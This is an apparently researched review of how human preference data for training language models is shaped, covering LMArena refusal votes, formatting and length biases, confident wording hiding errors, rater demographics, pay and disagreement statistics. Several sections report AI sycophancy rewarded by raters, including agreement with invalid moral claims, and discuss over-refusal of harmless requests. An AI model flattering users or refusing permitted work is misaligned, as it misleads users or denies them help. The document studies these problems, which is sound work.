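Models often refuse harmless requests, and users are right to vote against those refusals. To check whether this explained the votes, the researchers read the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. In these pairs, the rejected response had correctly declined a toxic request, and the chosen response often contained unsafe content.

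This is good evidence about those pairs but much weaker evidence about the rest. The feature is active in 16% of the dataset, but a language model found an explicit refusal in 8.8% of pairs, so nearly half of the pairs counted towards the 31 points may not contain a plain refusal. Even the strongest examples are somewhat debatable. In one, a user wanted a story hinting at a sexual relationship between a woman and her dog. In another, the user wanted an interview with the sole survivor of a plane crash, with hints that she had eaten the others. The chosen response wrote the interview, and the rejected one objected to the implied harm. Plenty of people would see the request as black comedy and agree with the voter's choice.

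When the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal, the penalty for avoiding sexual content did not change, so annoyance at refusals can't fully explain it. But the full list also includes a feature described as producing explicit content instead of refusing, which raised the win rate by just one point. LMArena users clearly dislike refusals, and in the clearest cases they prefer a toxic answer to a justified refusal. Finding out how many of the other votes against refusals were reasonable complaints about over-refusal would require sampling refusals from the whole dataset and sorting them by whether the request was harmful.

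Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the voters' choices, starting from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta. It chose the right response on only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would succeed on 25%. A score this far below chance means that the model usually ranked an unsafe response above the safe one. It could have learned this from votes for toxic content, or by generalizing from votes against over-refusal to dangerous requests.

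The researchers then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 pairs, starting with those where the refusal feature was strongest. Swapping all 1,000 raised safety accuracy to 46.2% and left performance in the other areas within the margin of error. The data came from two LMArena releases of roughly 100,000 and 140,000 votes, so a very small share of the labels accounted for much of the problem. The corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the score doesn't show whether it became more likely to favour refusing harmless requests.

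LMArena also uses these votes to rank models publicly by Elo rating, a score from chess that rises with each win and falls with each loss. When the researchers recalculated the ratings with the same 1,000 labels swapped, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Swapping the labels gives wins to the models that refused, so some movement was inevitable, but the size of the shifts shows that a model's rank depended heavily on how often it refused requests. Anyone who thinks the users were right to object to those refusals would keep the original order.

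### Layout and length

Formatting affects choices more consistently than most traits. Almost half of the LMArena pairs differ in their use of headings, lists and bold text, and raters tend to choose the formatted response. In Community Alignment, no trait lowers a response's chance of being chosen more than writing prose instead of a list.

Raters sometimes have a good reason to prefer lists. One Community Alignment rater explained that a list made a planned cycling route easier to follow. But the label doesn't include the explanation, so a reward model may also learn to favour bullet points where they don't belong, such as in a condolence letter. PRISM raters slightly favoured responses without lists, and Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's raters prefer paragraphs. This preference varied more from person to person than any other in that dataset. A reward model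 that gives a response the same score for every user will mostly follow the majority.

Movva and colleagues call length a well-known preference in many datasets, citing *A Long Way to Go*, a 2024 paper by Singhal and colleagues. They held length constant in their main analysis, so those results can't show whether raters prefer it. When they removed that control, features resembling length appeared among the expressed preferences.

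More recent votes suggest that extra length no longer helps. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* analyzes 49,383 votes on 51 models, with data up to June 2026, from people in Britain and the United States who talked to two anonymous models and picked a winner. It reports odds ratios, where 1 means that a trait makes no difference and values above 1 mean that it helps. After accounting for each model's general strength, the ratio for verbosity was 0.96, so the wordier response did very slightly worse. In their comments, people praised thorough answers and complained about "walls of text".

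Prolific supplies raters, so it has an interest in showing that ordinary people judge well. The report is not peer-reviewed, a language model scored the traits, and outsiders can't check the result because the company doesn't release the conversations. The result may also reflect changes in the models. If both responses are already long, a rater gains little from the longer one.

### Confident wording hides errors

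Raters can see at once whether a response has bullet points, but checking whether it is true takes work. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how raters judge both quality and accuracy. Models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. One group of raters, recruited through Prolific, scored each output from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked. A separate group checked the same outputs for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusal.

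The researchers collected ratings for 900 outputs and estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresenting the source text lowered it much less. Harmful content had no measurable effect, but it appeared in under 1% of outputs, too few for this experiment to test it well. Raters agreed least about factual errors, at 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals.

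Some pairs included a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters rightly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them. Irrelevance doesn't make a statement false, and the instructions had told raters to judge facts in absolute terms. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters' overall impression of a response influences their other judgements.

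A second experiment tested whether tone alone can create such an impression. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write authoritatively or cautiously, and in complex or simple language. One group of people rated the resulting 1,500 outputs for overall quality, a second for errors, and a third for assertiveness and complexity. Changing the tone might also change how many mistakes a model makes, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

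Overall, raters missed factual errors that these checks found, and they missed more when the writing was assertive. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but raters reported more.

Assertiveness also correlated with the overall quality score at 0.68, and complexity at 0.53. These correlations don't show whether the traits raised the scores, since good answers may simply sound more confident. The comparison with expert labels is stronger evidence because it shows that raters missed errors the experts found. But the experts were the researchers themselves, who knew what they expected to find, and the models date from 2023.

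Newer results mostly agree. Prolific found that the response with better-calibrated confidence was slightly less likely to win (odds ratio 0.91), and Movva and colleagues found that definite answers did better on Reddit. In PRISM, by contrast, raters disliked definite opinions on contentious subjects, although they also disliked models that wouldn't answer. People may want certainty on practical questions, such as how to fix a boiler, but balance on contentious ones, such as abortion, and a reward model needs to learn the difference.

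### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is the trait researchers most often blame on human feedback. They usually cite *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023). According to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), that paper showed that both people and reward models often prefer a well-written sycophantic response. Yang and colleagues add that later papers repeated the explanation without checking whether the sycophancy came from earlier stages of training. When they tested three open models, they found that most of the sycophancy was there before preference training began.

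Preference labels can reward sycophancy even if they aren't its main cause. *ELEPHANT (2025)* compared chosen and rejected responses to 1,404 requests for personal advice, mostly from PRISM and LMSYS, plus 99 from the AI-labelled UltraFeedback. Chosen responses contained significantly more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the way the user had framed the problem. This result alone doesn't show that people reward bad advice, because emotional validation can be appropriate, such as when someone has just lost a job.

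A study has to establish whether the user was right to separate warranted agreement from flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues did this for HH-RLHF, LMArena and Community Alignment in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made a claim. A language model judged whether the claim was valid and rated each response on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It agreed with human labels on about 92% of 398 examples.

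The measure is the share of pairs in which the chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. In HH-RLHF, for example, the chosen response was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs, less agreeable in 24.9%, and equally agreeable in the rest, which gives a gap of 10.6 percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | LMArena | Community Alignment |
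|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement occurs where the user was right, and raters do nothing wrong by rewarding a model for confirming a true statement. The last row is more worrying, because it covers claims such as a user's insistence that reading a partner's private messages is fine because they were suspicious. LMArena voters tend to choose the response that goes along with such claims, and by a wider margin than for true factual claims. HH-RLHF's raters only slightly prefer agreement here, and Community Alignment's slightly prefer a challenge. As the consequences of a claim become more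 serious, the gap grows from 7.8 to 16.3 points on LMArena but shrinks from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

The study comes from Meta, which also made Community Alignment, the dataset with the best results, and some of the same researchers worked on both. Community Alignment also had the smallest gap with two other graders, so the result is less likely to be a grading error. But 69.8% of its pairs were tied on agreeableness, perhaps because one model wrote all four responses. If responses hardly differ in agreeableness, raters have little chance to reward it.

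Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that rewarding warranted agreement can also cause problems, because a model trained on a dataset full of valid claims may learn to associate agreement itself with reward. This is another case of the sustainability problem, since the model learns a wrong general lesson from labels that are each sensible.

On LMArena, the two responses usually come from different models. If the more agreeable model is also better in other ways, raters will seem to reward agreement more than they do. Across all of Prolific's votes, the more sycophantic response won more often, with an odds ratio of 1.33, but the ratio fell to 1.12 after Prolific accounted for each model's strength. Prolific attributes the drop to weak models that happen to be sycophantic. That explanation seems backwards, because sycophantic models that usually lose would make sycophancy look less rewarding.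 The drop would make sense if the more sycophantic models tended to be stronger.

The adjusted effect on any single vote is small. With an odds ratio of 1.12, a response that is one standard deviation more sycophantic than usual relative to its rival would have a 53% chance of winning an otherwise even contest. The same advantage in achieving what the user wanted would give it a 56% chance.

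## Who are the raters, and how does their work shape the labels?

Small groups of paid workers supplied most of the early preference data. Later projects recruited raters in several countries and recorded who they were. LMArena's voters rewarded agreement with invalid claims about morals and relationships far more than HH-RLHF's raters did. Both the people and the task differed between these two projects, and it is hard to tell which mattered more.

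### The people behind the main datasets

Kirk and colleagues compared PRISM's participants with the demographic details that earlier projects had published.

| Project | People described | Country | White | University degree | Under 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 19 of about 40 contractors | Philippines 22%, Bangladesh 22%, US 17%, others | 32% | 89% | 74% |
| HH-RLHF, main raters | 28 | All US | 68% | 71% | 46% |
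| Anthropic's red-teaming | 115 of 324 | All US | 82% | 64% | 25% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | US 26%, UK 23%, 36 others | 65% | 59% | 50% |

Only 19 InstructGPT contractors responded, so each counts for about five percentage points and those figures are a rough guide. OpenAI hired the contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It chose people who did well on a test of their sensitivity to different groups' preferences and ability to spot harmful text.

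Anthropic's 28 main raters gave more than 80% of its feedback. If that share holds for the 169,352 comparisons in HH-RLHF, they averaged over 4,000 choices each, compared with a median of 19 per person in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. One rater's dislike of clarifying questions, for example, could therefore affect thousands of labels. Outsiders can't check for this, because the released data doesn't link choices to individual raters. The total number of raters is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues give it as 115, but this is also the number of red-teaming raters who answered Anthropic's survey, so the true total is probably higher.

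Less is known about LMArena's voters. Kirk and colleagues describe them as a narrow community from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. These users mostly asked for help with coding and other practical tasks, and the project did not collect their demographic details.

OpenAI checked whether InstructGPT pleased only the people who had trained it. It hired a separate group of raters who had produced no training data, and their preferences between models were similar to those of the original raters. The researchers also divided the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by the remaining group. This small gap suggests that the contractors had fairly similar preferences. But the new raters came from the same suppliers,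 so these results don't show that the model's users would agree.

### How PRISM tested the effect of the rater pool

In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited PRISM's participants, all English speakers, through Prolific. They aimed to match the British and American samples to census figures and set up smaller studies in 31 other places. Participants first answered a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted AI to behave. They agreed strongly that responses should be factual, but were divided on how important it was for a model to reflect their own values, which they rated 54 out of 100 on average.

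The researchers then asked each person to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant continued the conversation with the model they scored highest. Every score is linked to the participant's survey answers, so researchers can compare the choices of different groups.

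Participants' backgrounds somewhat influenced what they asked. Older participants raised elections and travel more than younger ones, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. Still, most topics attracted a mix of people. Even when several participants asked the same question, such as whether God exists, they preferred different responses.

The researchers used 6,669 conversations, with equal numbers of each type, to test whether model rankings also depended on the participants. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and a small model from the French company Mistral rose seven in Africa. Rankings also varied by subject. An open model called Zephyr did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

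Chance may explain some of the regional shifts. When the PRISM researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, which of the top ten models came out ahead depended heavily on who was drawn. Only 60 participants came from Asia, and 118 from Africa, most of them South African. PRISM is therefore good evidence that a small panel gives an unstable ranking, but weaker evidence about what Asians or Africans prefer as groups.

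The researchers also simulated letting a small panel choose one model for everyone. They drew panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people, found the model each panel rated highest, and calculated how the wider population had rated it. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a worse model. Panels drawn from one group, such as men, tended to choose models that suited other people less well.

An average across a population can hide worse results for some groups. In the American sample, panels of 100 white participants appeared to choose better models for the population as a whole than representative panels of the same size, but worse ones for non-white participants. Even the most popular model in that sample had only a 45% chance of receiving the top score when it appeared with three others, so no model was most people's first choice.

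### Values missing from the responses

Raters with different preferences can't show how they differ if all the responses lean the same way. Zhang and colleagues studied this problem with a survey of 15,000 people, separate from the collection of Community Alignment. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose one of four responses to each. Three were hand-picked, one balanced and two from opposite ends of a scale of values. The fourth was an ordinary response from a Llama model.

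The main analysis used two scales from research on the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasize personal autonomy.

In all five countries, people's choices centred on the balanced responses, but many people leaned in each combination of directions. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, their responses almost always leaned secular and self-expressive, and their range covered only 41% of the human scores. The models leaned less strongly that way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some produced more traditional responses in Hindi. Collecting data only in English can therefore narrow the range of responses as well as the pool of raters.

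Some of the variation between people is probably due to chance, because each person's position on the two scales is based on about 14 choices in total. People clicking at random would also get scores scattered around the middle. The models' uniformity is more certain, because the researchers repeated the test 20 times for each model.

Making models' word choices more random didn't reliably produce responses with more varied values. Asking one model for deliberately different responses had helped with traditional values, and it also raised the share of sets with at least one survival-leaning response from 30% to 53%. Community Alignment varies the language as well as the responses, and 66% of its comparisons are not in English, compared with 1% for PRISM and none for HH-RLHF.

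### Who decides what is toxic?

Raters with different backgrounds can also disagree about whether a text is toxic. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites a study by Sap and colleagues, who found that raters' identities and beliefs influence how they label toxic language. Kirk and colleagues cite several other studies in which demographic background affected labels.

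Disagreement about what is toxic can also determine which response a rater prefers. In a hypothetical example, a user asks for a joke for a wedding speech. One response teases the groom's mother about her accent, and the other is bland. A rater who finds the first joke affectionate may choose it because it is funnier. Another, who grew up hearing people mock their parents' accents, may choose the bland one. If only one of them rates the pair, the dataset will contain one choice and no sign that anyone would disagree.

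This matters most when developers let raters decide what counts as harmful, as Anthropic did for HH-RLHF. All of its surveyed raters lived in the United States, and most were white. Their choices may differ from those of other groups, but nobody can measure the difference from HH-RLHF alone. DICES, a dataset of safety judgements, is better suited to this because it has several raters for each conversation and records their demographics.

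OpenAI's moderation service flagged only 634 of PRISM's 106,554 texts, or about 0.6%, even though participants were invited to discuss controversial subjects. (The paper's main text gives 0.06%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) Most of the flagged texts came from people, with 1.7% of participants' prompts flagged and 0.2% of models' responses. Kirk and colleagues warn that the service may miss harmful content, so the true figures could be higher.

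### Instructions, time and pay

Instructions can change a label even if the rater stays the same. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models. The same person could reasonably choose a detailed answer to a dangerous question when labelling and reject it when evaluating.

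OpenAI's current instructions seem to be more specific. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, describes leaked guides for contractors who rate responses to real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then score and criticise several responses. The guides specify a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", and contractors also train the model to be less sycophantic and to avoid presenting itself as human. Such rules could counteract some of the preferences that raters show without guidance, but the documents don't show how well the contractors followed them.

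Project Lily's contractors also have to guess what the user wanted. They sometimes see a summary of the user's earlier chats, but they can't ask the user anything. PRISM's participants and LMArena's voters wrote their own prompts, so they knew what they wanted, though not necessarily whether the answer was true.

PRISM's participants took 70 minutes on average, and those who held conversations scored about 49 responses each. That is less than a minute and a half per response, including time spent on the survey and on writing prompts. This may be enough to judge tone, but it leaves little time to check facts.

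Raters' pay varies widely. PRISM paid £9 an hour, and Community Alignment paid between $28 and $90, depending on education and country. Both rates come from the researchers' own records. Some of OpenAI's assignments paid more than $50 an hour, according to a worker's account in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). None of these projects tested whether higher pay produced better labels. Community Alignment also trained its raters, tested their attention and audited their written explanations, so pay was only one of several differences between the projects.

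Harsh conditions are better documented in content moderation and safety labelling than in preference work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite reports of repeated exposure to violent and abusive material, high daily volumes, insecure contracts and little mental health support. The same suppliers may hire people for both kinds of work, and preference raters can also see prompts about suicide or abuse, but it is unclear how many preference raters work under comparable conditions.

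### Raters who use AI, or stop trying

Some raters have used AI tools for work that developers pay to have done by humans. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reports that suppliers have dismissed several OpenAI contractors for this. He interviewed three contractors and obtained internal documents, one of which indicates that a project can involve more than ten thousand people. Two of the three said that colleagues had lost their jobs over AI use, and one said it happened "all the time". Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

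There is strong evidence that AI use is banned, because the documents prohibit it and Mercor, a company that supplies some of the contractors, confirmed that it removes people who break the rule. How often people break it is less certain, because the contractors' estimates are impressions from work chats, where people tend to post examples that already look suspicious. It is also unclear whether the dismissed workers had let AI choose the ratings or only write their summaries and comments.

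Suppliers have trouble catching contractors who use chatbots. According to one document, the reviewers who check other contractors' work must not use AI detectors, because the tools are unreliable. They look for repetitive words, frequent dashes and suspiciously fast work. Of these signs, only speed would reveal that a chatbot had picked a rating, because a rating is just a click, with no text to check.

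In a small, earlier check for PRISM, Kirk and colleagues inspected 100 texts submitted by participants, whom they had asked not to use language models, and judged that none were machine-written. Even if they were right about all 100, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%. A detector also classified most of the longer texts as human-written, but it rated one answer as 88% likely to be AI-generated, although the researchers thought it was clearly the work of a person. They did not check whether AI had influenced the scores. When they asked participants how they used language models, a few mentioned Prolific studies, though they may have meant studies about AI.

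A fourth contractor told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response, to sabotage the models. Suppose 80% of careful raters would choose response A. If one label in ten is random, A's share falls to 77%. If one label in ten comes from saboteurs who always pick the response they consider worse, it falls to 74%. Sabotage lowers A's share twice as much as random choice in this example, but A still has a large majority.

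AI-assisted ratings could be harder to correct. If many raters consult the same chatbot, their labels will share its biases, such as favoring its own writing style. The raters will then appear to agree independently, even though their agreement comes from one source.

### Can strain change what raters prefer?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that distressing or exhausting work could also bias many labels in the same direction. They call a lasting change in a rater's emotions or attention during the work a "rater state shift". They hypothesize that raters under strain come to prefer responses that validate feelings immediately, mirror the user's emotions and put off giving advice. They expect this mainly for prompts about distress, loneliness or loss.

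A simple formula shows why a larger dataset might not remove such an effect:

observed preference = unstrained preference + f × δ

Here f is the share of labels that raters produce under strain, and δ is how much strain changes the probability that a rater chooses a given response. If strain affects a fifth of the labels and raises that probability by 15 percentage points, a response that would otherwise win half the time wins 53% of the time. Doubling the number of labels doesn't change this three-point shift if f stays the same.

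Raters who share working conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between labels within a group is 0.1. The standard formula for clustered surveys divides the number of raters by 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1, or 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

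The direction of the effect is also a guess, based on research into attachment and on evidence that people use their mood as a cue when judging quality. But a tired rater might just as easily lose patience with emotional language, or choose the shorter response.

Testing this hypothesis properly would require either records of what each rater saw and chose over time, which only the companies have, or an experiment that varies working conditions. If the same raters' choices did not drift during a session, after accounting for changes in topic, model and instructions, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

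Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan an audit of finished models that outsiders could run. It would use 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and measure features such as how soon a response validates the user's feelings. Their proposed pilot compares three training stages of a Tulu 3 model. GPT-4o supplied preference labels for this model, so the pilot could find an emotional style in the responses but couldn't attribute it to tired human raters. They present the pilot only as a test of their measuring tools.

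### More varied raters or more careful ones?

Recruiting a wider range of people and helping each person judge carefully solve different problems. A wider pool can reveal that many users want a religious reply to news of a bereavement, or that a joke offends people the original raters had never met, and it makes the average less dependent on a few individuals. But raters may still choose between the two answers in each pair just as hastily. PRISM's participants came from far more countries than HH-RLHF's, but they had little time to check whether an answer was true.

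Averaging over more raters also doesn't remove an error that most of them share. Raters recruited through Prolific missed more factual errors when the writing sounded assertive, and a larger group with the same weakness would make the same mistake and appear more certain of it. Fact-checking, specialist knowledge and more time per response address that problem directly, but they don't supply values missing from the rater pool. An expert can verify every claim in a reply about grief without knowing whether a religious user would want it.

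On a fixed budget, paying for more raters leaves less money for the other remedy, more time on each label. Yet adding raters sometimes helps only if they have enough time. For example, a Brazilian rater is more likely than an American one to notice bad advice about Brazilian tenancy law, but only if the project assigns them that prompt and gives them time to read the answer.

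## When raters disagree or contradict themselves, what has been recorded?

Most preference pairs have only one rater, but projects that collect a second opinion often find that raters disagree. Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which they call "quite high". A separate group that OpenAI hired for comparison, who had not taken its screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. In an earlier project on summarising Reddit posts, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020), the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, give or take four points.

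### What an agreement rate measures

Two people who choose at random between two responses will agree half the time, so 73% is less impressive than it sounds. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance agreement is 50%, then 73% agreement gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.46, a little less than halfway from guessing to perfect agreement. By the same calculation, the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and raters gives a kappa of 0.26.

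Chance agreement is higher when one label dominates. Suppose two raters each mark a random 5% of responses as toxic and the rest as harmless. They agree on about 90.5% of responses, but their kappa is about zero. When toxic text is rare, a raw percentage can therefore make careless raters look good, while a few honest disagreements can sharply lower kappa. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow written rules for their behaviour, attributes its raters' low kappas to this effect, since most of the responses complied.

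An agreement rate also doesn't show how disagreement is spread across pairs. Raters would agree 73% of the time if they split 84 to 16 on every pair, or if they were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest. A perfect reward model could predict 84% of choices in the first case but only 73% in the second. InstructGPT's reward models predicted about 72%, which might be close to the limit or well short of it.

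Newer datasets with several raters per pair show how common disagreement is. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels for two of them. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four raters each, who said which response they preferred and how strongly. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each, who scored every response from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as contested if raters preferred different responses, unless all the preferences were slight. They found that 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so it showed less disagreement than the full dataset Nvidia had collected.

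Agreement can be lower still when the subject is emotional. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of models' emotional intelligence, three people compared responses, and each pair of them agreed 49% to 63% of the time. The two who agreed least also differed most in background, but three people are too few to show that background was the reason.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Agreement is evidence of reliability, which is how closely repeated or independent judgements match. Reliable judgements can still lack validity, which is how well they capture what they were meant to capture. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, gives the example of a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. If five reviewers check only the eligibility rules, all five will pass the answer, even though a citizen who follows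 it could miss the deadline.

Shared mistakes like this are a risk in preference data, where raters have missed errors in assertive writing. A developer who keeps only the pairs on which raters agree will get a more reliable dataset that still contains the shared errors. Low agreement doesn't prove that the labels are invalid either. Two people who want different kinds of bedtime story can each report their own taste accurately and still disagree.

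### Why raters disagree

Suppose a user writes, "My sister has stopped speaking to me. What should I do?" Response A lists steps for getting back in touch. Response B offers sympathy and asks what happened. Four raters choose A and one chooses B.

The fifth rater may have clicked the wrong button. The prompt is also ambiguous, because it doesn't say whether the user wants comfort or a plan. Perhaps this rater takes "helpful" to mean supportive, while the others take it to mean practical. The rater may also have different values from the others and believe that nobody should pressure an estranged relative. Or they may have had no preference and clicked B to get to the next task.

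A label looks the same whether it reflects a misclick, instructions that people read differently, or a difference in values. A developer would want to throw out the misclick, rewrite the instructions, and keep a record of the difference in values.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues read contested pairs to try to work out what caused the disagreement. The table lists the most common causes. A pair could have several, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

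| Apparent source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Whether to refuse on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

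Disputes about safety appear only in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Its raters often disagreed about how a model should refuse, such as whether it should criticise the request or just decline it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. They are probably right that the differences are seldom pure noise, but they can't rule out carelessness, because they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters. If someone clicks at random on a pair in which one response is much longer, the result looks like a disagreement about length. When three of the researchers independently classified 50 further pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

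### What reward models do with contested pairs

When people disagree about which of two responses is better, a reward model should in principle give the two nearly equal scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether reward models do this by training some from Llama 3 8B on the majority's choice for each pair and others on every rater's label.

They then checked whether the gap between the two scores revealed which pairs were contested. They measured this with AUROC, which here is how often a contested pair has a smaller gap than a pair on which raters agreed. Random guessing would score 50%. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 44% and 49%, and training on every label did not help. Two larger published reward models scored 40% and 49%. For all of these models, the gap was about as large on contested pairs as on pairs where raters agreed.

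A single score has no way to express that some people love a response and others hate it. The researchers therefore trained models that give each response a mean score μ and a variance σ², where the variance stands for how much people differ about it. The difference between two responses then has a mean of μA − μB and a variance of:

σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB

Here ρ accounts for people's tendency to judge similar responses alike. During training, a difference within half a point of zero counts as a tie, and larger differences count as slight or significant preferences. These models identified the contested pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and they predicted individual choices as accurately as the ordinary models did. This is an improvement, but they still missed many contested pairs.

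AI judges have the same fault. When the researchers used a language model to compare MultiPref's responses, it picked a winner in 73.8% of contested pairs and 73.1% of pairs with high agreement. They also used one of their new models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge. In 21 of these, one model had complied with a request that another refused, and the judge always favored the response that complied. A model deliberately designed to be cautious would therefore lose points.

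*Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure* (2026) argues that pooled choices cannot show the conflicting preferences of subgroups, however large the sample. In the landlord pair, 60 of 100 raters chose response A. Perhaps 60 people would always choose A and 40 would always choose B, or perhaps all 100 lean slightly towards A and would each choose it six times in ten. Both would produce a 60/40 split at any sample size. But if the same people rated the pair again, everyone would repeat their choice in the first case, and only 52% would in the second.

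### Does the rater have a preference at all?

Ordinary datasets almost never include the same person's answer to the same question twice. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) think this is a serious omission and argue that researchers have put great effort into combining preferences without first checking that the labels are preferences.

Their argument comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. They had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. These answers are called non-attitudes. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others later found that people often construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. They may choose A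 over B, for example, but give B the higher score when they rate each separately. HH-RLHF's raters made choices and PRISM's gave scores, so the same people might have seemed to want different things in the two projects.

Economists have also questioned whether choices reveal what people want. Lambert cites Amartya Sen, who argued that a choice is not the same as a preference, and Albert Hirschman, who argued that people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, a rater might choose a flattering response but wish that flattery influenced them less.

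One experiment suggests that raters don't hold their choices very firmly. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Still, people can forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked even if they had a good reason at the time.

Ghafouri and colleagues divide raters' responses into four kinds: non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artefacts such as misreading the task, and genuine preferences, which may still be unsettled. They propose four tests to tell them apart:

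- **Time.** Does the rater give the same response the same score on another occasion?
- **Framing.** Does the score survive a change of wording that leaves the meaning alone?
- **Order.** Does the choice depend on which response comes first?
- **Related items.** Does the rater take a coherent position across different questions about the same value?

For each of the first three, a rater's result is the share of repeated items on which their answers match. On a 100-point scale, two scores within about 15 points of each other count as a match.

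Passing these tests doesn't make a label valid. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent even if the developer meant something else. One with no real preference could also pass the time test by always picking the longer response.

### The same response, scored twice

Some PRISM participants happened to score the same text more than once, although the dataset was not designed to test consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of almost identical prompts from the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. Of 683 pairs, 136 (20%) were inconsistent. But people should give different scores to different responses, and only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical responses. In 44 of those 65, the responses also came from the same model.

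| Kind of response | Cases | Example of one rater's scores for the same text | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for "Hi there! How can I help you today?" | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | Improve the question; interpret with caution |
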